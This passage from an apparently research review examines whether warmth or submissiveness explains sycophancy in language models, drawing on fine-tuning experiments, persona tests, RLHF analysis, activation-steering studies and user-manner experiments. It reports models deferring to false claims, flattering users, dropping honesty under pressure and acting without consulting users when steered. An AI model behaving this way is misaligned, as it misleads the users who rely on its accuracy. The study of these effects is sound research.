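This equation has many solutions, including *a* = 6.8 and *b* = 0 if warmth caused the whole increase in errors, and *a* = 0 and *b* = 17 if submissiveness did. In the second case, replies that were equally warm but no less dominant would not have increased errors. Comparing the warm models with the cold ones doesn't separate the two effects, because the cold replies may also have differed from the warm ones in both warmth and dominance.

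Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth. They argue that changes related to warmth still probably caused the errors, because cold training on the same conversations preserved accuracy. This is a good argument that the conversations and training settings weren't the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of indirectness.

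A better design would rewrite the same replies in four styles (warm and dominant, warm and submissive, cold and dominant, and cold and submissive) and train a model on each. If warmth causes errors, both warm models should do worse than both cold ones. If submissiveness causes them, the warm-dominant model should be about as accurate as the cold-dominant one. Human raters would need to confirm that the four styles differ as intended. A quicker but rougher check would apply the status score from *HumT DumT* to replies the warm and original models have already written, although any chatty text tends to score low in status.

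### Training without a change of tone

The study in *Nature* also lacks a control model trained on the same conversations without rewriting. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added this control. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and fine-tuned three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on either the original replies or warm versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the three question sets that both studies used to measure it.

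| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Training on unchanged replies did about as much harm as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training text and the test tasks. ShareGPT consists largely of long conversations, while most test items are single questions.

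This result seriously challenges the warmth explanation, but the two studies are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues' training seems to have damaged their models more generally. For example, their DeepSeek model lost 27 points on GSM8K after training on the original replies, whereas the warm models in *Nature* kept their scores on that test. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and mostly asked for short or multiple-choice answers. Their explanation doesn't easily account for the cold models in *Nature*, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and stayed accurate. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune the five models from *Nature* on the 3,667 replies as ChatGPT originally wrote them.

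Their sycophancy test can't settle the question either, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer in 94 to 96 per cent of cases before any fine-tuning, which left almost no room for an increase. Warm training changed these rates by no more than 2 points.

Shi and colleagues then prepared 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions and had warm replies. After training on these, the three models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points, which supports the idea that mismatched data caused most of the factual errors. But the models' honesty scores fell by 23 points in Llama, 13 in DeepSeek and 9 in Qwen on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with the belief it states without pressure. Since the models kept their factual knowledge, this drop looks more like deference than forgetting.

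The MASK result calls for caution because the test has only 125 items and its scores are erratic. Qwen's honesty score rose by more than 30 points after training on ShareGPT, whether or not the data was rewritten to be warmer. The experiment also lacked a version with test-like questions and no special tone. Still, the evidence that warmth is not to blame is stronger for factual accuracy than for honesty under pressure.

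The particular effect of sadness didn't clearly reappear when Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Averaged over these emotions, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in the warm one. In DeepSeek, it fell by 4 points in the original and 1 in the warm version.

Prompts had mixed effects in this study too. The warm instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent, but raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 39.0 to 64.6, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason more carefully.

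### Models that play agreeable characters

Researchers can also change a model's manner by giving it a character to play. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) describes a test of 13 small models using 275 personas written for the study, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described each persona, which gave the persona an agreeableness score. The model then played the persona and responded to 4,950 opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?" Software scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

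In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlations in these models ranged from .22 for MiniCPM4 to .87 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the other four, the smallest Qwen model agreed with everything whatever its persona, and the correlation was negative in GPT-OSS 20B, at −.48. When Shah and colleagues compared the more agreeable half of the personas with the less agreeable half, the largest difference in their results tables was 1.28 standard deviations. (The abstract gives 2.33, which doesn't match the tables.)

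But personas of any kind usually made models less sycophantic than they were without one. The same nine models all agreed with users less on average when they played a character. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as a generic assistant and only 0.05 on average across the personas. Its persona scores have standard deviations of 0.08 for sycophancy and 0.20 for agreeableness, so the slope of the line relating them is:

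0.87 × 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.35

The average persona had an agreeableness of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A persona with the maximum of 1 has a predicted sycophancy score of 0.05 + 0.54 × 0.35 = 0.24, well below the generic assistant's 0.36. An assistant can therefore yield to users more than the most agreeable persona it plays, so a high agreeableness score isn't necessary for sycophancy. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an explicit character anchors a model's behaviour.

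The experiment has the same ambiguity as warmth training, because human agreeableness mixes warmth and submissiveness. The questionnaire's subscales could help separate the two, but the published analysis uses only the total score. Sympathy and altruism concern caring about people, while cooperation, as Shah and colleagues use the term, means a preference for avoiding conflict. If sympathetic personas that don't mind conflict agreed with users as often as conflict-averse ones, warmth would be the better explanation.

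The prompts also contained opinions on ethics, politics and personal choices, and the study did not check whether agreement was justified. A persona that agreed with a reasonable opinion scored as sycophantic, so the correlations show that agreeable personas agree more, but not that they sacrifice accuracy to do so.

### Why warmth and agreement might go together

The link between warmth and giving way to users could come from human writing. People tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect their relationships, so a model trained on their text may learn that kind words go with evasive content. The link could also come from human raters, if they reward assistants for agreeing with them, or it could be an artefact of the rewriting and fine-tuning. These explanations can all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

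| Explanation | Extra errors when nobody has stated a belief | Warmth training before any training on human preferences | Training on the same replies without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | mostly where the truth is unwelcome | has the same effect | does little harm |
| Human raters | few | has a much weaker effect | does little harm |
| Artefact | about as many as with a false belief | has the same effect | does as much harm |

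The first column of predictions favours an artefact, since about four fifths of the average gap on plain questions appeared even when the user stated no belief. Human text can explain why three of the models did worse with sad users, but not why they failed at trivia, where a correct answer such as "piccolo" would upset nobody. In the last column, the experiments by Shi and colleagues also favour an artefact, but the accurate cold models in *Nature* count against one. No result so far tests the middle column, because Ibrahim and colleagues used only models that developers had already turned into assistants.

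The oldest explanation is that models learn sycophancy from human raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants and linked it to human judgements that favour agreeable replies. Newer measurements, including those in *ELEPHANT*, show a weaker preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in three collections of human choices, subtracting the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable.

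| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right. The worrying exception is Chatbot Arena, where people voting on replies from competing models strongly favoured those that backed users' invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Community Alignment, which gathers choices from people in five countries, shows a slight preference against such replies. Whether human feedback rewards sycophancy therefore depends a lot on who gives it and what they are judging.

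A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which replies people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce replies with high predicted rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. Suppose a model writes ten replies that agree with a mistaken user and ten that correct the mistake. If three of the four highest-scoring replies agree, training towards those four would raise the share of replies that agree from 50 to 75 per cent, even if the two groups had the same average reward.

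Developers can also use a language model to judge replies, and its instructions may reward deference as if it were kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking guides for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness guide penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony guide rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. In circumplex terms, these guides describe warm submissiveness rather than warmth alone.

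They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with these guides, and with opposite ones that suppressed each value. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases when the guides emphasised the values, 36.9 per cent when they suppressed them and 37.9 per cent with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rate was higher with emphasis than with suppression, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, emphasis raised the rate for some and lowered it for others. The experiment shows that a badly written definition of kindness can teach deference, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

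Users' reactions give companies a further reason to build affirming assistants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people trusted an affirming model more and were more willing to use it again, although it made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. By contrast, the observers in the Social Sycophancy Scale study, who weren't being affirmed themselves, trusted obsequious chatbots less.

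## Do models represent warmth and deference as separate directions?

Warmth training made models warmer and less accurate, but researchers can't tell from error rates whether the models also became more submissive. They can look for evidence in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent each word or part of a word. The model updates these numbers in dozens of successive layers as it processes text. If warmth and deference change the numbers in different ways, a model could in principle become warmer without deferring more often. Experiments have separated praise from agreement fairly cleanly, but warmth and deference are harder to separate. Steering two models towards positive emotion made them warmer and more sycophantic.

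### How to compute a direction

The usual method starts with two sets of examples, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't, and subtracts their average activations:

Direction = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result is an activation direction. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

Steered activation = original activation + α × direction

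A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Imagine a model with only two, in which warmth affects only the first and deference only the second. A researcher collects eight replies:

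| Type of reply | Number of replies | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| warm and deferential | 3 | (4, 4) |
| warm and firm | 1 | (4, 0) |
| cold and deferential | 1 | (0, 4) |
| cold and firm | 3 | (0, 0) |

The warm replies average (4, 3) and the cold ones (0, 1), so the warmth direction is (4, 2). The deferential replies average (3, 4) and the firm ones (1, 0), so the deference direction is (2, 4). Dividing the sum of the products by the product of the lengths gives the cosine:

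(4 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ (√20 × √20) = 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8

Warmth and deference look closely related here only because most of the warm examples were also deferential. With two replies of each type, the directions would be (4, 0) and (0, 4), and their cosine would be 0. The imbalance also affects steering. Adding the unbalanced warmth direction to a cold, firm reply moves it to (4, 2), which is halfway to full deference. Adding the balanced direction instead moves it to (4, 0), which is warm and still firm.

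A cosine near zero can also mislead. In activations with 2,048 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so nearly perpendicular directions for warmth and deference don't show that the model uses the two traits separately.

A direction may also predict a trait without causing it. Suppose deferential replies usually contain the word "sorry". A direction that registers apologies would predict deference well, but adding it might only produce more apologies, as in the timid correction about left-handed scissors. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) gives a real example from Qwen 3.5-35B. Two probes, which are simple formulas that predict a trait from activations, were almost equally accurate, one at predicting eagerness to use tools such as web search and the other at predicting willingness to take risks.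 Steering along the first probe's direction made the model use more tools. Steering along the second's produced no bolder behaviour, but it raised the share of tasks in which the model used no tools from 38 to 70 per cent. Yap calls the risk direction causally inert, although it clearly affected tool use.

### Praise and agreement

Praise belongs on the warm side of the circle and deference in its lower half, so testing whether models separate praise from agreement partly tests whether they separate the two axes. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built conversations around sums and simple facts. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the reply either agrees or gives the right answer, with or without a remark such as "You are brilliant". They independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the reply included praise, which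 avoids the imbalance in the eight invented replies. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

They computed directions for praise, for agreement with false claims and for agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. The two agreement directions were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, but their cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and then rose somewhat. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

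Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three of the models along each direction. The table shows the average change in the intended behaviour across layers, in percentage points. The number in brackets is the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | False agreement | True agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
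| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation is good but not perfect, since steering Llama towards praise also changed how often it agreed. The separation partly held up in more natural conversations. In a test where users kept pressing a false assumption, steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for true agreement. Neither direction changed how often it praised the user.

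If praise is warm and agreement is submissive, the circumplex would predict that their directions are nearly perpendicular. But it doesn't distinguish agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one, since neither axis measures accuracy.

Praise is also only one form of warmth. The warm correction in the scissors example shows concern for the user without praising them, and concern might be more closely linked to deference than praise is. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise into short factual answers and acknowledge that they did not test flattery in natural conversation.

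Other researchers have steered sycophancy with a single direction. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues for finding and controlling "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as cheerfulness or sycophancy that a model may develop during fine-tuning. A single sycophancy direction can work even when praise and agreement have separate directions. If some of the examples used to find it contain praise and others false agreement, the average difference points partly towards both, and adding it can increase both.

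### Different ways of giving in

Deference may not have a single direction either. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in about facts with giving in about opinions. The model first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on a matter of opinion, and the user then pushed back. For each model and each kind of dispute, they collected 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't.

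In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for giving in on facts and on opinions had a cosine of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of dispute as on its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering Llama with the matching direction changed how often it gave in by 22 percentage points on facts and 59 on opinions, compared with 11 and 19 points for the other direction. A probe trained on factual disputes scored 0.91 on opinion disputes in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama (chance is 0.5). Gemma therefore seems to represent both kinds of giving in similarly, while Llama largely separates them. Baez and colleagues warn that unnoticed differences between the two sets of conversations could account for part of the result.

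People can also give in for different reasons, and Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for similar distinctions in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to play three characters: one who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to win approval and one who yields to avoid conflict. Each character and a neutral version of the model responded to the same 948 situations, such as pressure from a group. The researchers then subtracted the neutral version's activations from each character's to isolate what the character added.

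From layer 14 onwards, a probe could tell the characters apart perfectly. Their replies were much harder to distinguish. GPT-4o mini sorted them into five categories with 57.8 per cent accuracy, and it recognised the conflict-avoider in only 18.7 per cent of cases, about chance level.

The perfect separation may only reflect which instructions the model received, since each character had its own. Jain and colleagues addressed this by encouraging the three kinds of agreement through situations, without character instructions. A probe still identified the kind of agreement 96.7 per cent of the time. This is better evidence, although they concede that the wording of the situations could explain the result.

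The three characters also shared a main direction and differed mainly in smaller ways. This may be partly because all three descriptions included flexibility, a willingness to accommodate others. The flatterer and the conflict-avoider differed most, and the warm character was closer to the conflict-avoider than to the flatterer. This order fits the circle if the flatterer is lively and warm, the conflict-avoider is submissive and the warm character is in between, but nobody rated the characters for warmth and dominance.

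The neutral version's activations were closest to the conflict-avoider's in about 85 per cent of comparisons. Jain and colleagues conclude that training with human feedback may make models avoid conflict by default. Alternatively, the instructions to avoid conflict may simply have changed the activations least. Removing the characters' main directions had little effect on their behaviour, and the study did not test whether steering could turn one character into another.

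### Extraversion and assertiveness

If sycophancy were simply agreeableness, the two should have similar directions. An earlier paper, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), compared a sycophancy direction with directions for the six HEXACO traits, which include agreeableness, using 200 pairs of contrasting examples for each. The experiment covered four small Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Overall, the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion, not agreeableness.

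HEXACO defines agreeableness differently from the Big Five, which may be part of the explanation. It emphasises forgiveness, leniency and patience, and a person can have all three without flattering anyone. Extraversion includes liveliness and social confidence, which fit the effusive praise for the scissors shop better than the apologetic surrender. On this interpretation, the models' sycophancy direction points towards the upper right of the circle.

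The sycophantic examples may also simply have sounded enthusiastic. If so, the direction would have picked up enthusiasm, just as the invented warmth direction picked up deference. The researchers wanted more varied examples to keep the traits from getting mixed up. They also found a notable similarity between sycophancy and honesty-humility, the trait most opposed to insincere flattery, and suggest that the modesty component of honesty-humility may explain it. All these results are preliminary because they come only from cosines, without any steering.

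Assertiveness, which should lie near the top of the circle, may also have several parts. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to predict human assertiveness ratings for 645 texts, including online comments and persuasive arguments. The activations for the most assertive texts fell into two clusters, which the researchers labelled emotional and logical after reading summaries by ChatGPT. Removing the emotional direction worsened the model's predictions for many kinds of text, while removing the logical one mainly affected the logical texts.

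Only 25 texts counted as highly assertive, so more data is needed to confirm the clusters. The model was also judging other people's writing, and a direction that helps it recognise a forceful argument may not affect whether it keeps its own position when a user objects.

### Acting alone or asking the user

Yap looked for five separate traits in Qwen 3.5-35B when it works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks and deference. Its tools let it search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user.

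Steering towards autonomy at α = 2 reduced the average number of questions per task from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But the other four directions also made the model ask fewer questions. The table shows their effects at the same α, in standard deviations.

| Steering direction | Whether the model asked the user | Number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
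| Autonomy | −0.94 | +1.00 |
| Tool use | −0.68 | +0.62 |
| Persistence | −1.29 | +0.25 |
| Risk-taking | −1.29 | +0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 |

Yap concludes that one axis of behaviour, from asking the user to acting independently, lies behind all five traits. The directions themselves were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.086, so different changes inside a model can lead to similar behaviour. (Most of the directions came from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret.)

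The scoring makes this axis look stronger than it is. A task counted as deferential if the model asked the user anything and as autonomous otherwise, so the two scores had to be opposites. A model that did nothing also counted as autonomous. This matters for the persistence and risk-taking directions, which reduced questions most but hardly increased other actions. The number of other tool calls, measured separately, rose clearly for only three of the five directions.

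Even if the axis is real, asking the user a question isn't the same as being submissive. A dominant doctor asks patients many questions, and a timid employee may carry out a bad plan because questioning it feels rude. Given the scissors message, a model could research shop rents, write a business plan and order the stock without asking the user anything. It would be acting very autonomously while still accepting the claim that half of all people are left-handed.

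The effect of the deference direction supports this distinction. Yap defined deference as following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions. Steering towards it made the model ask fewer questions, which would be strange if asking were deferential but makes sense if the model simply followed its instructions. The axis is therefore best understood as autonomy in tasks. Connecting it with interpersonal dominance would require showing that steering towards autonomy also makes the model contradict users or speak to them more firmly.

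### Steering towards positive emotion

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The directions for "loving", "happy" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing positive emotion made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher.

The post then reports a similar attempt to separate positive emotion from approval-seeking in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. The emotion directions came from thousands of short stories, 600 for each emotion. The positive direction was the average of the directions for "happy", "loving" and "proud", and the compliance direction was the average of those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. The test used 100 prompts containing questionable claims, such as bad business ideas and pseudoscience, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether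 each reply endorsed the claim and whether it sounded warm.

Without steering, Qwen endorsed the claim about 20 per cent of the time and Gemma about 17 per cent. Steering towards positive emotion made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Steering towards compliance raised sycophancy to about 80 per cent in Qwen and 62 per cent in Gemma, but the two directions overlapped heavily. After the overlap was removed from each direction, steering towards positive emotion still increased sycophancy, while steering towards compliance did not, and the replies stayed warm.

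The post interprets this as evidence that positive emotion drives sycophancy and approval-seeking does not. It also reports that the remaining compliance direction lowered sycophancy, but in Qwen the rate fell only to about 18 per cent, two percentage points below the unsteered rate. A safer conclusion is that this direction didn't make Qwen more sycophantic.

Removing the overlap doesn't necessarily isolate a trait either. In the example with eight replies, subtracting the part of deference that lies along warmth gives:

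(2, 4) − 0.8 × (4, 2) = (−1.2, 2.4)

In the invented model, this "pure" deference direction also makes replies colder, even though deference is unrelated to warmth. The steered models stayed warm, so this distortion probably didn't occur in them, but the calculation could have removed something else that matters for sycophancy.

The directions also don't match the axes of the circle very closely. Of the three positive emotions, only "loving" is clearly about someone else, and pride may be closer to dominance than to warmth. Approval-seeking usually involves friendliness as well as submissiveness. Directions for "submissive" and "deferential" were computed but not used for steering. They fell between the compliance group and a group containing shame and social anxiety, which is roughly where the circumplex would put them, between warm and cold forms of submission.

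### A decisive test

The four styles suggested for warmth training would also serve here: warm-dominant (WD), warm-submissive (WS), cold-dominant (CD) and cold-submissive (CS). With equal numbers of replies in each, researchers could compute both directions from the average activations at the same layer:

Warmth direction = ½ (WD + WS) − ½ (CD + CS)

Dominance direction = ½ (WD + CD) − ½ (WS + CS)

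Each style should have equal numbers of replies that agree with the user and replies that correct them, and the user should be right half of the time. If the dominant replies always disagreed, the dominance direction might only capture disagreement. Dominant replies can also agree, as in "Yes, that's right. Book it today."

The researchers would then steer along each direction on new questions and have people rate both warmth and dominance. They should also record errors when the user states a false belief and when the user states none, because warmth training increased both. Possible results of steering towards warmth include:

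| What steering towards warmth does | Dominance | Errors with a false belief | Errors with no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only warmth | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Makes the model submissive | falls | rise | unchanged |
| Makes the model agree without a submissive manner | unchanged | rise | unchanged |
| Damages the model's accuracy generally | may change | rise | rise |

Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much damage any disturbance causes. Steering towards dominance is just as important, because it would show whether a firmer model also becomes colder. The test should include several models, since facts and opinions shared a direction in Gemma but not in Llama, and whether warmth and dominance share one might also depend on the model.

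## Does a model answer a dominant user with submission?

People tend to answer friendliness with friendliness and dominance with submission. If language models did the same, a pushy user would make an assistant more deferential, and some of what looks like a sycophantic character would be a reaction to the user. The evidence that they do is mixed at best. In a test of 106 models, nearly all agreed less with users who asked for confirmation confidently than with users who asked tentatively, but they agreed more when users announced what they had chosen.

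### Complementarity in people

In 1969, Robert Carson stated the principle of complementarity, which holds that behaviour tends to evoke a response similar in warmth and opposite in dominance. On the circle, this is a reflection across the warmth axis. Behaviour with warmth W and dominance D tends to evoke a response at (W, −D), so behaviour at angle θ tends to evoke a response at −θ. Donald Kiesler's 1983 version, which *Interpersonal complementarity and gender* summarises, pairs the quadrants in the same way. Friendly dominance and friendly submission evoke each other, as do hostile dominance and hostile submission.

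A cheerful, insistent user at 45° should therefore draw warm submission at 315°, like the apologetic surrender in the scissors example. An arrogant user at 135° should draw cold submission at 225°, like the cold compliance, so only friendly pressure should produce anything like fawning.

Sadler, Ethier and colleagues (2009) tested the principle in *Are We on the Same Wavelength?* with 50 pairs of students, each a man and a woman who had never met. Each pair had 20 minutes to agree on the personality of a third person. Four observers watched the last ten minutes on video, using a joystick to rate one partner's warmth and dominance from moment to moment, and rated the other partner in a separate viewing.

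| | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between partners | .51 | −.43 |
| Range across pairs | −.11 to .84 | −.83 to .09 |
| Pairs with the predicted sign | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Average for people who never interacted | .03 | .01 |

For the last row, Sadler and colleagues matched each woman's record with those of men from other pairs. The near-zero results show that the correlations in real pairs came from the interaction. The correlations of .51 and −.43 are moderate, corresponding to about 26 and 18 per cent of shared variance.

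Dominance is harder to judge than these averages suggest. *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system* applies the joystick method to parents and teenagers. About half of the variation in overall dominance complementarity depended on the rater, and only 10 per cent reflected consistent differences between families. Averaging the ratings of four observers, as Sadler and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

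Complementarity also depends on the setting. Hopwood, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Properties of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics*, found it in all six of their samples, totaling 603 pairs. Strangers and people working together complemented each other more on warmth but less on dominance than people who knew each other well or were in conflict. Someone asking an assistant for help is more like a stranger with a shared task, so even a very human-like model might show only weak complementarity on dominance.

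Timing creates another difficulty. In *Spontaneous interpersonal complementarity in the lab* (2022), observers rated 182 people in pairs every ten seconds. Both kinds of complementarity were strongest within the same ten seconds, but from one interval to a later one, dominance tended to draw dominance instead of submission. A chatbot starts to write only after its user has finished, so the delayed effect may be the better comparison. It predicts that a model would answer a dominant user with dominance.

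### Rebuttals and tag questions

If complementarity holds for language models, a model should concede to an insistent user, assert itself with a deferential one, and respond warmly to a friendly one. To test these predictions, researchers have to change the user's manner without changing the question.

Most rebuttal tests challenge a model's correct answer and count how often it gives way, which doesn't separate the effect of the user's pressure from that of the claim. A fairer test would keep the claim the same and vary how forcefully the user makes it, comparing "Sorry, I'm probably confused, but wasn't it 1815?" with "No. It was 1815." Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, cites two studies that come closer to this. Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy increased as users moved from asking a question to stating a view to expressing conviction. Bhalla and Gligorić found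 that models shifted further towards users who expressed more commitment to their view. Both results fit the prediction that models answer dominance with submission, although conviction may also suggest that the user knows something.

Parikh's own experiment used 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each model had to answer yes or no to a question that was neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"), confident ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or tentative ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh tested both options in every decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. The table shows the models' average rate of agreement in three versions of the experiment.

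| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" | Models that agreed more with "maybe?" than "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% | 103 of 106 |
| The same, with both names listed | 31% | 29% | 59% | 102 of 103 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% | 103 of 106 |

If "right?" is the more dominant way to ask, these results are the opposite of what complementarity predicts. Part of the difference may come from the meaning of "maybe". A model can agree both that Luna might be the better name and that Willow might be, without contradicting itself. The last version is less open to this reading, and the difference there is smaller but still 21 points.

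However, when the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", the models agreed 24 percentage points more often than with the neutral question. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most. GPT-5.6 Luna (the shared name is a coincidence) agreed 48 per cent of the time when the question was neutral, 20 per cent when it ended in "right?" and about 96 per cent when the user had settled on an option. A model that yielded to confident users would have agreed more in both cases. Ending the question with "correct?" had almost the same effect on each model as ending it with "right?". Parikh concludes that the models respond to the construction of the request.

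These messages are hard to place on the circle. A user who adds "Right?" is pressing for confirmation but also asking for reassurance, which a very dominant person might not need. A user can also be sure of a cat's name without trying to control the conversation. Someone would have to rate the messages for dominance to settle this. The drop in agreement also doesn't show that the models became more assertive, because a "no" can mean disagreement or a refusal to choose. When a human coder read 47 longer replies that began with "no", 24 were refusals or amounted to "it depends".

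In five of six model families, the oldest models agreed at least as often when the user asked "right?" as when the question was neutral, while the newest agreed less often when asked "right?". Asking "right?" raised agreement by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Parikh can't separate the effect of release date from that of growing capability.

Parikh also tested four open models at different stages of training. Before they were trained as assistants, none of them clearly distinguished "maybe?" from "right?". Afterwards, they agreed with "maybe?" 10 to 28 points more often than with "right?". If models had learned how to treat confident people by imitating human conversation, some difference would probably have appeared at the earlier stage. In these four models, the difference seems to come from the later training.

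### Status and hostility

Evidence about the user's status is less direct. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between warm and original models was smaller when users deferred to the model or admired it. This fits complementarity, but they didn't measure how assertive the replies were.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked at hedging, the use of words that express uncertainty. They had three small models write messages from imaginary users with various traits, and trained probes to recognise warmth and competence in the models' activations. They then applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations. Depending on the model, replies to messages that a probe scored as certainly competent contained 50 to 69 per cent fewer hedging words than replies to those it scored as certainly incompetent.

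The study's list of competence traits includes "dominating" as well as "motivated", so the probes may partly measure dominance. If so, the models were firmer with dominant users and more tentative with submissive ones, which again contradicts complementarity. But the messages also differed in content. A muddled question may deserve a hedged answer whoever asks it, and the study didn't have different kinds of user ask the same question.

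Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, wrote 192 messages from users who describe manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour and ask the model to approve. Such users would mostly belong near the arrogant-calculating octant, on the cold side of the circle, so complementarity predicts cold submission from the model. Instead, four models corrected the user in 90.4 per cent of their replies, reinforced the behaviour in 3.8 per cent, gave mixed replies in 5.1 per cent and refused to answer in 0.8 per cent.

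The seriousness of the behaviour made a large difference to the response. Qwen3-Next corrected every user who described a serious transgression, but reinforced 23 per cent of those who described something ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a user told their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's impulsive spending, and asked the model whether it was natural that the parents trusted the user more. Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that the user was treating the siblings as less worthy of consideration.

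These users are domineering towards their families and colleagues, but they come to the model for approval, so they may behave quite differently towards it. The content also changes with the severity, so the models could have been judging only the content. Henestrosa and colleagues could have separated the effect of the user's manner from that of the content by having a humble user and an arrogant one describe the same act.

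The models also differed in warmth when they corrected the same set of users. Software that detects emotions in text gave Llama 3.3's corrections an average score for caring 8.4 times as high as Claude's. Complementarity would require each model to be colder towards colder users, but the study has no friendly users for comparison.

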